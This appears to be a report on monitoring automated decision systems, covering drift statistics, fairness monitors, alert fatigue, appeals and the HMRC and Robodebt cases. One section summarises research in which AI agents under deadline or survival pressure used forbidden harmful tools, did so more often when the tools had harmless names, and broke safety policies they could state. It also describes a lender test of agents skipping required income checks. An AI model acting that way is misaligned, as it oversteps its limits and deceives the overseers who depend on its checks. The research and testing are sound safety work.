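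The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other software. The OCC addressed these on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence in general. The OCC suggests judging a system more by the consequences of failure than by its technical sophistication. It says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, for example, could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

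This framework, which isn't binding on banks either, comes closer to the lender's exercises. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may test how it would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system, keep working without it and recover. The amount of human review may depend on the number of cases, the consequences and whether the bank can reverse a decision. The framework distinguishes between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who monitors the system and has the "practical ability to intervene". A test with planted errors would show whether overloaded reviewers have that ability.

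### Agents under deadlines and threatened losses

A lender's agent might collect documents, request missing records and prepare a decision. Unlike a scoring model, it can respond to a deadline or a target in its instructions. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such pressure leads agents to break rules. It used 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or spreading itself without permission). Each scenario gave an agent a task and two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful. The instructions said that either tool would complete the task, but warned the agent not to use the harmful one and explained what damage it would do. The safe tool then always returned an error message showing that the agent was not at fault.

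The researchers ran each scenario under six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks. The pressures included shortages of time, money and other resources, and threats to the agent's survival. The researchers increased the pressure in steps and recorded which tool the agent chose.

All four models that the researchers examined most closely chose the harmful tool significantly more often under high pressure than under no pressure. Of the four, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score for harmful choices under pressure, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. More capable models were not consistently safer. These models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones, but a deployer can use the same method on any agent.

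Tool names also had a large effect. When the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but kept their functions and the warnings the same, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. An agent might likewise refuse to use a function called "skip income check" but use the same function if it were called "fast-track approval". The researchers also found that models could state a safety policy correctly and then violate it, so asking an agent about the rules can't replace watching what it does.

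The test is severe because the safe tool never works, so an agent that obeys the warning can't finish its task. At a lender, the agent could usually pass the case to a person, so a realistic test should include that option and count how often the agent takes it. The scenarios also involved far more dangerous actions than skipping a check on a loan, which an agent might do more readily because it seems less serious.

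The lender could adapt the test by giving its agent 300 past applications for which the income-checking service keeps failing. The agent has instructions to verify every income, but can refer a case to a reviewer or approve it without the check. One version has no deadline, while the other includes a message warning that the branch will miss its monthly target and lose money unless the agent closes the case within ten minutes.

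Suppose the agent skips the income check in 6 cases without the deadline and 27 with it, a rise from 2% to 9%. If 2 of those cases are skipped in both runs, the agent skipped 25 only under pressure and 4 only without it. McNemar's test for flipped decisions gives a statistic of 13.8, which is clearly significant. The lender should also run the calm version twice to see how many decisions change by chance. If the pressure does cause the difference, the lender can remove targets from the agent's instructions, but staff may still paste an urgent message into a case. Making the software reject any approval without a completed income check is safer, and the lender can then repeat the test to confirm that the block works.

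## Detecting drift in decision patterns

Even if the lender's software, agent and reviewers pass every test, the results apply only to the applicants, data feeds and staff of the test period, all of which can change later. Reviewers, for example, may learn that the software is usually right and stop reading the files. The gap between groups can also change between two audits without anyone knowing why, as it did in Barcelona.

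Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, measured this kind of change in the records of 1.74 million operations on US veterans. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Differences in performance between racial groups and between the sexes shifted over the decade, which no check in 2013 could have shown. They also tested adjusting each model whenever its predictions for the whole population got worse. When the gaps between groups were changing, these adjustments closed some gaps and widened others. A hospital that monitors only overall performance could therefore improve a model for the average patient while making it worse for women. Because the study examined many measures without correcting for their number, its evidence that gaps change over time is stronger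 than its evidence for a change in any particular gap.

There is less evidence that monitoring catches such changes in time. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine reported an evaluation from live use. An earlier review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), found that methods for tracking drift and accuracy were more mature than those for tracking fairness and other aspects of responsible use.

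### A dashboard for the lender

The lender could follow its decisions on a dashboard with eight panels.

| Panel | What it plots | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Applications per hour, and how many time out | A surge, a broken web form or a failed feed |
| Missing data | The share of blank or invalid values in each field, by source | A bank or credit bureau has changed its format |
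| Inputs | The distribution of income, age and other fields, next to a reference period | Different applicants, or a different way of recording the same ones |
| Scores | The share of applicants in each score band | New inputs, or a new version of the model |
| Approval rate | The shares approved, refused and referred | Scores have moved across the threshold, or someone has moved the threshold |
| Group gaps | The difference in approval rates between groups, with the number of applicants in each | A change in who applies, or in how the software treats them |
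| Overrides | The share of recommendations that reviewers reverse, in each direction | Worse recommendations, or reviewers who have stopped checking |
| Error rates | Defaults among approved borrowers, next to the predicted number | Borrowers with the same records now repay differently |

The panels are most useful together. If the approval rate falls from 60% to 52% on the day that the number of missing incomes jumps, the likely cause is a broken data feed. If nothing is missing but incomes are lower, poorer people may be applying. If neither the inputs nor the scores have moved, someone has probably changed the threshold.

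The average prediction can stay the same even when the applicants have changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens when two inputs shift in opposite directions, one raising the predicted risk and the other lowering it. The lender should therefore plot every input separately. The paper also describes a case in which an input changes but the borrowers do not. A new company enters the market and runs a credit check on everyone. Each person's file now contains one more enquiry, so a model that counts enquiries rates them all as riskier.

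The error panel is the last one the lender can complete. If the lender counts a borrower as in default after three missed payments within 12 months, it cannot complete the panel for a year. Until then, it has to rely on the other panels for early warnings that applicants or decisions have changed, but those panels can't show whether the predictions have become less accurate.

The lender can add a ninth panel to find out whether the vendor has changed the software. Every week, the lender resubmits the same few hundred past applications. Because these applications never change, a change in their scores must come from the software. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this idea on language models that grade the output of other AI systems. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another, regrading a fixed set of items revealed the change in all 60 runs. If the software uses a language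 model, the lender should first measure how much its scores vary when nothing has changed.

### The population stability index

Banks usually summarise a change in inputs or scores with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides the scores into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band with the share in a reference period, often the data on which the vendor built the model:

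PSI = sum over bands of (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

In this example, the lender uses three bands.

| Score band | Reference share | Current share | Difference | Log of the ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

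No band can lower the total, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. A PSI of 0.063 therefore triggers no alert, although the lowest band has grown by half. If the lender refuses everyone in that band, its refusals have risen from 20% to 30% of applicants.

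*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the 0.1 and 0.25 limits to a 1994 book on credit scoring and calls them arbitrary because they ignore the number of cases. In the three-band example, chance alone would produce a PSI of 0.063 or more about 4% of the time with 100 applicants, but practically never with 1,000. The rule treats a PSI of 0.063 the same way in both cases.

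Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a moderate shift, with a true PSI of 0.1 across ten bands. The measured PSI reached the alarm level of 0.25 in 25% of samples of 100 cases but in only 0.03% of samples of 500, because larger samples tend to give results closer to the true 0.1. The lack of an alarm is a failure only if the lender cares about a shift of that size. The researchers therefore ask the lender to decide how far the share of cases in any band may move before it matters, and then calculate limits that account for sample size.

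### Comparing distributions without bands

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares incomes without grouping them into bands. For every income, the analyst finds the share of current applicants who earn that much or less, and the same share in the reference data. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If 30% of applicants used to earn $25,000 or less and 42% do now, and the difference is smaller at every other income, the statistic is 12 percentage points. The test then gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

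The test requires values with a natural order, so it suits incomes but not the channel through which people apply. Like the significance test for selection rates, it also flags trivial changes in large samples. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 customers whose male share rose from 50% to 50.5%. Under the test, the probability of such a change arising by chance is 0.15%.

Another method is to train a classifier to tell current applications from reference ones. If it does clearly better than chance on applications it has not seen, the two sets differ. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random current application as more likely to be current than a random reference one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. A flexible classifier can find changes in combinations of fields, such as an influx of young applicants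 with high incomes, even if the distributions of age and income each look the same. However, the result is harder to explain, and the classifier needs enough current cases to learn from.

### Adding up small gaps

These methods compare one period with a reference. A small change that persists may never look unusual in any single week. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the weekly excesses:

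Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

Here xₜ is this week's value, m is the normal value, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it, so good weeks can't build up a negative total that would offset later bad ones. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a threshold h.

A job platform might normally recommend men at a rate 2 percentage points higher than women. If the gap widens to 5 points and stays there, a cumulative sum with an allowance of 1.5 grows by 5 − 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 each week. Starting from zero, the sum reaches 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and then 6.0, so an alarm with a threshold of 6 goes off in week four. An alarm that requires a gap of 6 points in a single week would never go off, because the gap stays at 5.

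In real data, the gap varies from week to week. If about half of all applicants get a recommendation, and 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply each week, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 1 point, and the settings in the example work well. With 200 men and 200 women, the standard deviation is 5 points. Chance alone would push the gap past the simple weekly limit in about one week in five, and CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every ten weeks. Raising the CUSUM threshold from 6 to 20 would cut false alarms to about one every two years, but the platform would need about 12 weeks, on average, to detect the wider gap.

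Amazon SageMaker Clarify, one of several current tools that monitor gaps between groups, checks each window of data separately, so it can miss a small, lasting increase. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* instead uses CUSUM to add up any amount by which the gap in selection rates exceeds 11 percentage points. The paper tested this monitor on 21 models whose decision thresholds had been adjusted to reduce the gap. The monitor flagged nine within two steps, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 10 points. It flagged another five seven or eight steps into a simulated deterioration. It did not flag the remaining seven, including one whose gap reached about 13 points too near the end of the simulation for enough excess to add up.

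This version uses a fixed limit, whereas the job platform's bases its limit on the normal gap, and a deployer can run both. With a fixed limit, the platform's gap could grow from 2 points to 10 without triggering an alarm. A limit based on the normal gap would catch that change, but it would never flag a steady gap of 15 points if 15 was normal when monitoring began.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that plots such gaps in real time. The user writes a rule as a short formula, for example that the approval rates of two groups may not differ by more than a set amount. The tool plots each group's rate, shows the limit as a dashed line and marks every violation with a red bar. When there are few cases, the user can set the tool to pull its estimates towards a chosen starting value, which makes them less erratic.

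The researchers tried it on Google Play's content-moderation decisions from December 2025, which EU law requires the company to report. Software alone handled more than 90% of Italian and English cases throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% on weekdays but approached 100% at weekends. The researchers suggest there may be too few moderators fluent in some languages. With this weekly cycle, a monitoring tool that compared each Sunday with an average weekday would raise an alarm every weekend. Comparing whole weeks, or Sundays with Sundays, avoids this.

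FairMon can calculate a rate over a recent window or over the system's whole history. A long history gives steadier figures but hides recent changes. After 100 weeks with a gap of 2 points and 10 weeks with a gap of 5, the average over the whole period is only 2.3 points.

### Alarms when nothing has changed

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often common detectors raise false alarms. Each day for 30 days, the program drew a random batch of records from the reference data itself, a census dataset with 14 fields, so there was no drift. PSI, with ten bands and an alarm threshold of 0.2, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each batch had 50 records, and on an average of 1.6 days over five repetitions when each had 200.

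Much of this is predictable. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, where n is the number of cases and the degrees of freedom are the number of bands minus one. With ten bands, the mean of this distribution is 9, so the expected PSI is about 9/n. For 50 cases that is 0.18, just below the alarm threshold even though nothing has changed. The table compares Singh's results with what the approximation predicts if any one of 14 unrelated fields can trigger the alarm.

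| Cases a day | Expected PSI | Chance that one field reaches 0.2 | Predicted alarm days in 30 | Measured alarm days in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 35% | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.8% | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.04% | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.001% | almost none | 1.6 |

The prediction is right at 50 cases but far too low at 100 and above. Only a small part of the difference arises because the approximation is poor for small samples. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with ten equal bands and 100 cases, PSI reached 0.25 by chance 0.9% of the time, while the approximation gives 0.3%.

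Very small bands are a more likely explanation. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one such band can dominate the index and cause false alarms. Singh's program aimed for bands of equal size, but that is impossible for a field such as capital gains, where most values are zero. A band that normally holds 2% of people will be empty in 13% of batches of 100. An empty band makes PSI infinite, so programs often replace the zero with a tiny share. If the program uses 0.01%, the empty band adds about 0.11 to the index, more than half the alarm threshold, on top of the chance variation in the other bands. The experiment did not test this explanation. A lender can reduce the problem by merging small bands.

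The lender can also set the threshold by simulation instead of relying on the approximation. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a procedure that simulates many samples of the right size from the reference distribution, computes the PSI for each, and sets the threshold at a value that few of the results exceed. If the lender draws complete past applications and records the highest PSI among all the fields in each simulated day, the threshold will also account for the number of fields and the relationships between them.

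The other detectors raised far fewer false alarms. With 50 cases a day, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged 0.4 alarm days in 30 and the classifier averaged 3. With 200 cases a day, they averaged 0.2 and 0.4. But a detector can also raise few false alarms because it is insensitive, so Singh next made the people in the batches gradually older over ten days and counted the share of those days with an alarm.

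| Detector | Alarm days, 5 years older | Alarm days, 20 years older | Average delay, 20 years older |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 40% | 84% | 2.6 days |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 30% | 90% | 2.0 days |
| Classifier | none | 46% | 6.4 days |

The classifier, which raised an alarm only at an AUC of 0.6 or more, also completely missed a ten-year shift in age. The test favored detectors that examine one field at a time, because only age changed. The classifier was also a simple logistic regression, which can miss changes in how fields combine. The results give a small lender worried about changes in single fields a reason to prefer the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but they don't show which detector is best for more complicated changes.

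### Looking again every day

A test at the 5% level is designed for one look at the data. If the lender repeats it every week on new applicants, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such test will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it, even on a stable model. Li simulated a common industry practice of rerunning a 5% test on a rolling window whenever a new observation arrives. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

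Some newer monitors limit the risk of a false alarm however often someone checks them. They track a series of imaginary bets that something has changed. Suppose the job platform normally recommends half of all women. The monitor starts with $1 and multiplies the total by 1.2 for each woman the software doesn't recommend and by 0.8 for each woman it does. As long as the true rate is 50%, the bets are fair, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that the total ever reaches $20 to one in 20. The platform can therefore check the total after every applicant and raise an alarm at $20 without exceeding a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the rate has fallen to 40%, the total typically reaches $20 after about 150 women.

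With this guarantee, the monitor takes longer to detect a change that comes late. After 1,000 women at the normal rate, the money will typically have shrunk to about a billionth of a dollar, and the monitor would need more than 1,000 further women to detect the fall to 40%. Monitors that adjust the size of their bets to past results lose less. *What Changed?* (2026) addresses the problem with a monitor that restarts. In the paper's simulations, the basic betting method raised no false alarms and took about 20% longer to detect a change. But the guarantee covers only one stretch of monitoring, so a platform that resets the monitor after every alarm needs a stricter threshold to limit false alarms over the system's lifetime. Farran's monitor, which checks whether predicted probabilities match outcomes, detected changes about as often as the strongest alternatives but took much longer when the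 change affected only part of the data.

Watching many panels multiplies false alarms in the same way as watching for many weeks. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 14 fields, each test may raise a false alarm only 0.36% of the time. The lender then needs about 80% more cases to detect a given change as reliably as before. Singh reports identical counts with and without the correction, yet concludes that it greatly reduced false alarms. The software had probably applied a correction in both versions, because fourteen unrelated tests at the 5% level would raise an alarm on about half of all days, far more often than Singh's uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did.

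Fewer panels would also reduce false alarms, but a single overall panel can miss a local problem. When Li slightly lowered quality in only one topic, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop, but one that pooled all topics never did.

### What a stricter threshold costs

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used CUSUM to monitor a gap in error rates between two groups of simulated patients. One group had commercial insurance, and the other had Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, or no insurance. The measure was the difference in false negative rates or false positive rates, whichever was larger. Each window contained 1,200 patients. The researchers introduced a shift in each of 48 runs and tried three alarm thresholds, set at multiples of the measure's normal standard deviation.

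| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | Windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 59 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 27 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 11 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 52 |

Doubling the threshold removed four-fifths of the false alarms, and the monitor detected only three fewer shifts. However, the average delay rose from about 1,800 patients to 3,400, and this understates the increase because the average leaves out shifts that the monitor never detected. A hospital where each false alarm takes a day to investigate might accept the longer delay, but it might prefer the extra alarms if the delay meant missing cases of sepsis.

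The researchers generated three sets of random patient populations, and most of the errors came from particular sets. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one set, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. In the set with the missed shifts, the gap varied more from window to window even before the shift, so the procedure set a higher threshold, which made the shift harder to detect. The patients were artificial, so the exact figures won't apply to a real hospital or lender, but the difficulty probably will. A lender that expands into a new region has to measure how much the gap normally varies there, rather than copy its old alarm settings, and then check whether the resulting threshold would still catch a change large enough to matter.

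## Finding single anomalous decisions and acting on alerts

Monitoring of averages and gaps can work well and still miss a family that loses its benefit by mistake, because one wrong decision in 10,000 barely changes an approval rate. To find the mistake, the deployer has to compare individual cases or hear from someone who knows the facts.

### Comparing one case with others

One check flags inputs unlike anything in the training data. A program compares each new application with past ones by adding up the differences in age, income and other fields, after dividing each difference by that field's usual spread. It flags the application if the total is large even for the most similar past ones. This can catch errors that checking each field separately would miss. For example, many applicants are 22 and many have 15 years' experience, but an application with both probably contains an error.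 The method can't find wrong decisions about ordinary-looking cases, and it flags people whose circumstances are merely rare.

Another check compares the decision with those on near-identical past cases. If a lender refuses a woman but approved 19 of the 20 past applicants most like her, someone should read her file. This check misses mistakes the system makes every time. If the software has always misread foreign payslips, it wrongly refused the similar applicants too.

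The lender can also run a second model and flag the cases where the two disagree. Suppose each model gets 5% of its yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the flags will catch 95% of the first model's errors, though in half the flagged cases the second model will be the one that is wrong. If the models share half their mistakes, perhaps because they were trained on the same records, the flags will catch only half of the first model's errors.

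A search can also target one kind of mistake. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* describes a procedure that rescores each application with the protected characteristics changed and can rank decisions by how far the score moves. Reviewing 5% of decisions using this ranking found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group. "Harmed" means that the system rejected the candidate but would have accepted the altered application. This definition excludes candidates whose résumés the software misread and those who lost out through a proxy that the tester forgot to list.

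### Overrides and appeals

Repeated overrides on one kind of case can reveal a design fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives hospital examples, including a reminder about newly admitted patients that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. But override rates also depend on the number of patients and how ill they are. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* adds that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because the patient is a known exception. A deployer therefore needs the reason for each override as well as the count. Override records also leave out every case that a reviewer never opened, or approved without reading.

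Appeals come from people who may know facts the software lacked, but most people don't appeal. Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of US public health insurance for older and disabled people, often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those, which is about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all refusals. If all refusals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones were reversed, 3.3 million would have been wrong. The true number is probably well below that, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and insurers may have reversed some refusals only because missing paperwork arrived. The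 figures also include decisions made without software.

Reversal rates depend on the appeal procedure too. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage but 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. In Medicare Advantage, any refusal that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may lead insurers to review appeals more carefully. Insurers have to publish only percentages, so a reversal rate of 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

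### Child benefit and flight records

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how claimants' phone calls exposed a faulty check on child benefit claims in Britain. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families and had matched claims with airline passenger data to find parents who had moved abroad. Its own indicators had not led it to stop the check.

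In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll tax records for signs that the parent still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC began a wider rollout in August 2025 with temporary staff. It judged the payroll search too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. By the end of October, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants before asking them for evidence. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided each suspension, but the data matching had determined whose claims they looked at.

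The passenger data included people who had booked a flight but not taken it, and left out journeys by ferry and train. A parent who flew out and returned by ferry therefore appeared to have emigrated. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reported on a family who cancelled a trip to Portugal in October 2023 because of a serious illness. HMRC wrote to them on 15 October 2025. A check for unusual inputs would probably not have helped, because these records looked just like those of parents who had left.

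HMRC's indicators tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented, but did not directly measure how claimants were affected. Complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise, perhaps because the check affected only 0.3% of the families receiving the benefit. The number of phone calls HMRC handled about the check rose from 132 (4% of its open enquiries) in the week of 15 September to 1,131 (13%) two weeks later.

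HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, as calls increased and journalists and MPs began to raise concerns. But it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week, and stopped only at the end of the month. If it had stopped before that week, it would have avoided suspending payments to about 5,600 claimants. The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee called the loss of the payroll check a "costly error", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told the committee that by late July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and 9,300 (39%) as ineligible.

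In Australia, appeals gave officials years of warning about the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015. The scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year to work out whether they had received too much benefit. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first six months and nothing in the next six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were out of work and entitled to benefit. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, a royal commission found 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that debts calculated this way were accurate, and 114 in which it accepted the method. The scheme ended only in 2020, after a court found it unlawful. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

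The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the manager of the appeals branch told the commission the branch's 400 staff couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. If whoever handled each case had recorded why the department lost, counting those reasons would have revealed the pattern without anyone having to read every decision.

### What false alarms cost reviewers

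About two in five of HMRC's suspicions were right. The share of correct flags is much lower when serious errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 decisions are seriously wrong, and a detector catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the other 9,990, which is about 100. Only nine of its 109 flags, or 8%, are right. The detector is still useful, because a random sample of 109 decisions would contain a serious error only about one time in ten.

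If each review takes half an hour, reviewing the 109 flags takes about 55 hours, or six hours for every error caught. Reading all 10,000 files would take 5,000 hours. Halving the false alarms would raise the share of correct flags to 15%, while catching the tenth error would raise it only to 9%.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise six of the nine errors but wrongly reverse five of the 100 correct decisions, they correct six errors and create five new ones. This risk would be lower if they got a second opinion before any reversal that would harm the person concerned.

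Computer security teams have struggled with false alarms for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts had any link to a real attack. People who see thousands of false alarms for each real one tend to stop reading the alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue.

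*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* combined a survey of doctors with prescription records. Although 76% found alerts helpful, 81% felt overwhelmed by the number, and 55% admitted dismissing alerts unread. The researchers then removed two types of alert, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. Those alerts had probably had little effect on prescribing, though a non-significant result can't rule out a small one.

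*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that each additional alert made an override more likely. Alert fatigue may explain this, but the alerts also appeared for repeat prescriptions, and a doctor has good reason to ignore a warning about a painkiller the patient already tolerates. The researchers suggest letting doctors silence such an alert for a year.

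In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, respondents found alert thresholds hard to set and said monitoring caused alert fatigue. Instead of choosing a threshold first, a deployer could set the number of alerts by how much time reviewers have. For example, reviewers with 20 hours a week could spend half an hour on each of the 40 most suspicious cases. The deployer can also plant known errors among the decisions to learn how many the detector misses.

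### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Outcome labels would settle many of these doubts, but the earliest labels can be misleading. Marks's letter gives running totals for the child benefit check.

| End of month | Cases closed so far | Share found ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 8% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 23,700 | 39% |

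HMRC cleared most eligible claimants by mid-November but generally took longer to confirm that a claim was ineligible, so in December more than nine in ten suspicions would have seemed wrong. The same caution applies to the relaunched check, because HMRC had closed only about 650 of nearly 4,100 enquiries when Marks reported that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible and compared this with the earlier 39%. A lender can avoid this mistake by comparing loans of the same age, for example by counting missed payments in each loan's first 90 days.

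Other labels never arrive. Suppose a lender approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 5,700 of those approved repay. Nobody learns whether the 4,000 refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can't observe whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned for trial. It also cites research showing that testing a credit model only on approved borrowers misrepresents its accuracy and fairness across the whole applicant pool.

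Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which the model accepts only one kind of applicant, and all of those applicants succeed. Each round of training on the accepted cases makes the model more confident in its rule, regardless of whether the rejected applicants would have succeeded.

The most direct remedy is to accept a few rejected applicants at random. If the lender approves 200 of the 4,000 and 150 repay, about 75% of the refused applicants would have repaid, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points. The lender has turned away roughly 3,000 people who would have repaid, though it may have had no way to tell them from the rest. The experiment results in 50 defaults and takes as long as the loans do. If the lender randomises only among applicants just below the threshold, it will lose less money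 but learn nothing about those further below it. Where a wrong acceptance could injure someone, random acceptance may be unacceptable.

Experts can instead re-examine a random sample of refusals. US states do this for unemployment benefits. Under the Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, they draw weekly samples from three pools of refused claims, grouped by reason for refusal. Investigators gather new evidence and interview people again. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, reports that 9–19% of refusals over ten years were improper.

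The samples can also show where the errors are. In 2023, 11% of refusals for insufficient earnings were improper. In 7% of all refusals of this type, the agency had recalculated the worker's earnings without trying an alternative qualifying period. By O'Rourke's figures, that group accounted for 36% of the improper refusals. But a state may have only about 150 cases a year in each pool, so a rate of 11% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

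An investigator can usually establish the right answer in an unemployment benefit case from the facts and the law, but in medicine the right answer is often uncertain. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological patients, treatment decisions determined which patients' recovery could be observed. The researchers used recorded outcomes where these were certain and experts' judgements, which they acknowledge are imperfect, for the rest.

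The lender can also estimate the missing outcomes. Without any assumptions, it knows only that between 57% and 97% of its 10,000 applicants would have repaid. The low end assumes that none of the refused applicants would have repaid, and the high end assumes that all of them would have. To get a single estimate, the lender can train a model on approved borrowers and use it to predict repayment for the refused applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes filling in outcomes this way to measure gaps between groups. If the model predicts that 80% of the refused applicants would have repaid, the estimated repayment rate for all applicants is 89%.

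*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind single-number estimates. First, among applicants with the same recorded details, acceptance must be unrelated to whether they would repay. This assumption fails if a loan officer hears on the phone that an applicant is about to lose her job and refuses her without recording the reason. Second, every kind of applicant must have had some chance of acceptance. If the lender always refuses people with a credit score below 500, it can't observe whether they would repay.

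### From an alert to a reopened decision

Naveed and colleagues found that software does much of the detection, while people still do much of the investigation and response. Suppose a second model approves a borrower whom the lender's software refused. The lender's reviewer first checks for a data fault by comparing the stored application with its source, and finds that the borrower's bank has started sending monthly income in the field for annual income.

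The reviewer then looks for everyone the fault could have affected, including people who never complained. Since the bank changed its format, 1,200 applications have used its data, and the software has refused 500 of them. A breakdown by region would have helped HMRC. Of the 826 claimants it investigated in Northern Ireland, 744, or 90%, were eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere. Many residents fly out of Northern Ireland and return through the Republic of Ireland, and flight data doesn't record them crossing the land border.

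The lender next has to decide what to do about the system.

| Action | When it fits | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Override the decision | The mistake affects one person | The same mistake in other cases |
| Change the threshold | Scores rank people correctly, but the cut-off is wrong | Scores that are themselves wrong |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The errors began with an update | A faulty data feed, which the old version would also use |
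| Shut the system down | The errors are serious and widespread, or nobody can explain them | The backlog, unless staff can take over |

Here the lender should hold all applications from that bank until it has repaired the feed. An override would help only one borrower, and a lower threshold would approve other people for no good reason. While it investigates, the lender should also stop any action that could hurt people. HMRC now gives claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payments.

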